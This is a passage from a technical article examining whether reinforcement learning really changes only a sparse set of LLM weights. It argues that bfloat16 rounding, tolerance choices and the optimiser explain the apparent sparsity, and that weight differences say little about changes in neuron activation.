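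The small steps can add up because training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in the 32-bit format float32. The model runs on a version rounded to bfloat16, and developers often release that version. Comparing two bfloat16 releases therefore misses any change too small to alter the rounded weights.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models by reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. The sparsity appeared only after rounding to bfloat16.

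*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same training run of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four number formats. The table shows the share of weights that changed each time the system copied updated weights to the part that generates text.

| Format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| Float32 | 99.46% |
| Float16 | 2.43% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

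These figures are for single updates. Over a whole training run, more weights cross a threshold, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in 4% to 31.5% of weights.

The learning rate matters for the same reason. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised it so that more updates would survive rounding, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that the share of non-zero bfloat16 updates grows with the learning rate. But developers can't raise the rate freely, because training can become unstable, as it did above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

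Using float32 throughout is a more direct test. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, and Zhu and colleagues report that the sparsity mostly vanished while task performance did not improve. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that sparsity did not consistently predict how much a model forgot, which counts against a suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it changes fewer weights.

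The way researchers count unchanged weights can exaggerate the sparsity further. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test can miss real changes. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tolerance and counted 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted only exactly equal values and got 53.8% for the same model.

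With their stricter test, Zhu and colleagues still found that reinforcement learning left far more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did (36% to 92%, compared with 0.6% to 18.8%). This sparsity is real in that a model running in bfloat16 uses exactly the same number wherever the stored value hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that training acted on only a few weights.

### A bias in where updates land

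Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding reveals an existing bias. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and reinforcement learning methods. In the layer they report in detail, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns that appeared early in training and persisted.

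The updates tended to fall on small weights and to avoid what Zhu and colleagues call principal weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of a weight matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Zhu and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, and that the structure left by pre-training steers these limited updates away from the strongest directions.

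Rounding alone could produce part of this pattern. If training moved every weight by the same amount, small weights would cross their rounding thresholds first in every run, so the sets of visible changes would overlap. The chance baseline doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if all the weights in a matrix were equally likely to change. Zhu and colleagues reply that float32 copies let small updates accumulate, so rounding can't be the whole explanation. But a large weight would visibly change only if its updates stayed in the same direction for long enough.

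They also rotated the weights of certain attention layers without changing the model's output, then trained it again. The overlap with the original run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the location of the updates depends on the existing weights, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small. Comparing float32 updates between weights of similar size would be a better test.

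Even if the bias is real, it concerns where weights change and not what the changes do. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that reinforcement learning had produced from the same starting point. In each layer, the two updates were almost at right angles to each other. Training can therefore change many of the same weights in two runs while moving them in nearly unrelated directions. (Noise in most weights could also hide a small component that the updates share.)

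### From weights to neurons

Suppose that the sparsity were real and that training changed a random 5% of the weights. A neuron in a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights in its input vector $k_i$. The chance that none of them changed is

$$0.95^{4096}\approx 6\times10^{-92}$$

which is effectively zero. A gated neuron has a second input vector and a value vector of the same length, so its chance of escaping is smaller still.

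Real changes aren't random, and in principle they could be concentrated in a few neurons. If the changed 5% of weights were all the weights of 5% of the neurons, the other 95% of neurons would be untouched. But the changes would have to be extremely concentrated to leave most neurons untouched. Even if each of a neuron's 4,096 input weights had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a fiftieth of the average, the chance that none of them changed would be only 1.7%.

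The available evidence suggests that the changes are scattered. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that each update changed fewer than 1% of weights, but that these were spread across almost every weight matrix. Hu and colleagues looked separately at the experts in their mixture-of-experts model, where changes might be more concentrated, and found that 98% of the experts' weight matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive updates. Neither result is a direct count of neurons, but both make it unlikely that most neurons go unchanged through a whole training run.

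The sparsest updates come from changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients so that most weights move by a similar amount. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that SGD roughly matched a version of Adam in reinforcement learning while changing only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests was 70.0% with SGD and 69.5% with Adam.

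If 0.02% of weights changed at random, about 44% of neurons would have all 4,096 weights in one input vector unchanged, but only about 9% would have all 12,288 weights in their three vectors unchanged. So even an update this sparse would probably change at least one weight in about nine out of ten neurons. The SGD updates were also distributed across the layers.

However, a touched neuron does not necessarily behave differently. Suppose that 205 of a neuron's 4,096 input weights change by 0.6% each, about one bfloat16 gap. Suppose also that the products of weights and inputs have similar sizes and random signs, as do the changes to those products. The dot product $k_i\cdot x$ then typically shifts by about 0.13% of its usual size. If every change pushes the dot product the same way, the shift is about 1.9%. Counting touched neurons would therefore make almost any update look widespread, even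 if most activations hardly changed.

A neuron's activation can also change when its own weights stay the same, because its input depends on earlier layers. Changing a single value vector in an early layer can therefore change the activations of thousands of later neurons.

The number of changed weights therefore gives no useful upper or lower limit on the number of changed neurons. Researchers still have to run both models on the same text and measure the activations.

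### What weights can contribute

Comparing weights can help researchers decide where to look. If all of a neuron's weights are identical in two bfloat16 models, any difference in its activation on the same text must come from earlier in the network. If the first several layers are identical, the search can start at the first layer that differs. Comparing weights seldom narrows the search this much after reinforcement learning, which usually changes some weights in every layer, but it can when a developer trains only certain layers.

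Researchers can also train selected weights and freeze the rest. Zhu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, choosing the weights before training. They tested one set that left out the large principal weights and, as a control, a random set of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
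|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| All except large principal weights (74%) | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random (74%) | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Principal weights only (50%) | 53.8% | 55.4% |

The selected weights did better than the random ones by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. Because the advantage is so small, the experiment is better evidence that training can work through many different sets of weights than that it needs a particular set. The subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues trained in their earlier retraining experiment was enough, but the random control here suggests that a random subnetwork of the same size might have done nearly as well.

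A researcher can test which weights the original fine-tuning relied on by restoring some of them to their base values in the fine-tuned model. A useful test restores only the weights of the candidate neurons and compares the result with restoring other neurons whose weights changed by similar amounts. Restoring every changed weight would recreate the base model, so it would not show which weights mattered.

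Restoring neurons' weights can have a very different effect from restoring their activations, as Sun and colleagues' rankings suggest. If a behaviour's rate falls from 60% to 20% when a researcher restores the candidate neurons' activations, but only to 58% when the researcher restores their weights, most of the change in those neurons' activations comes from changes to other weights, probably in earlier layers.
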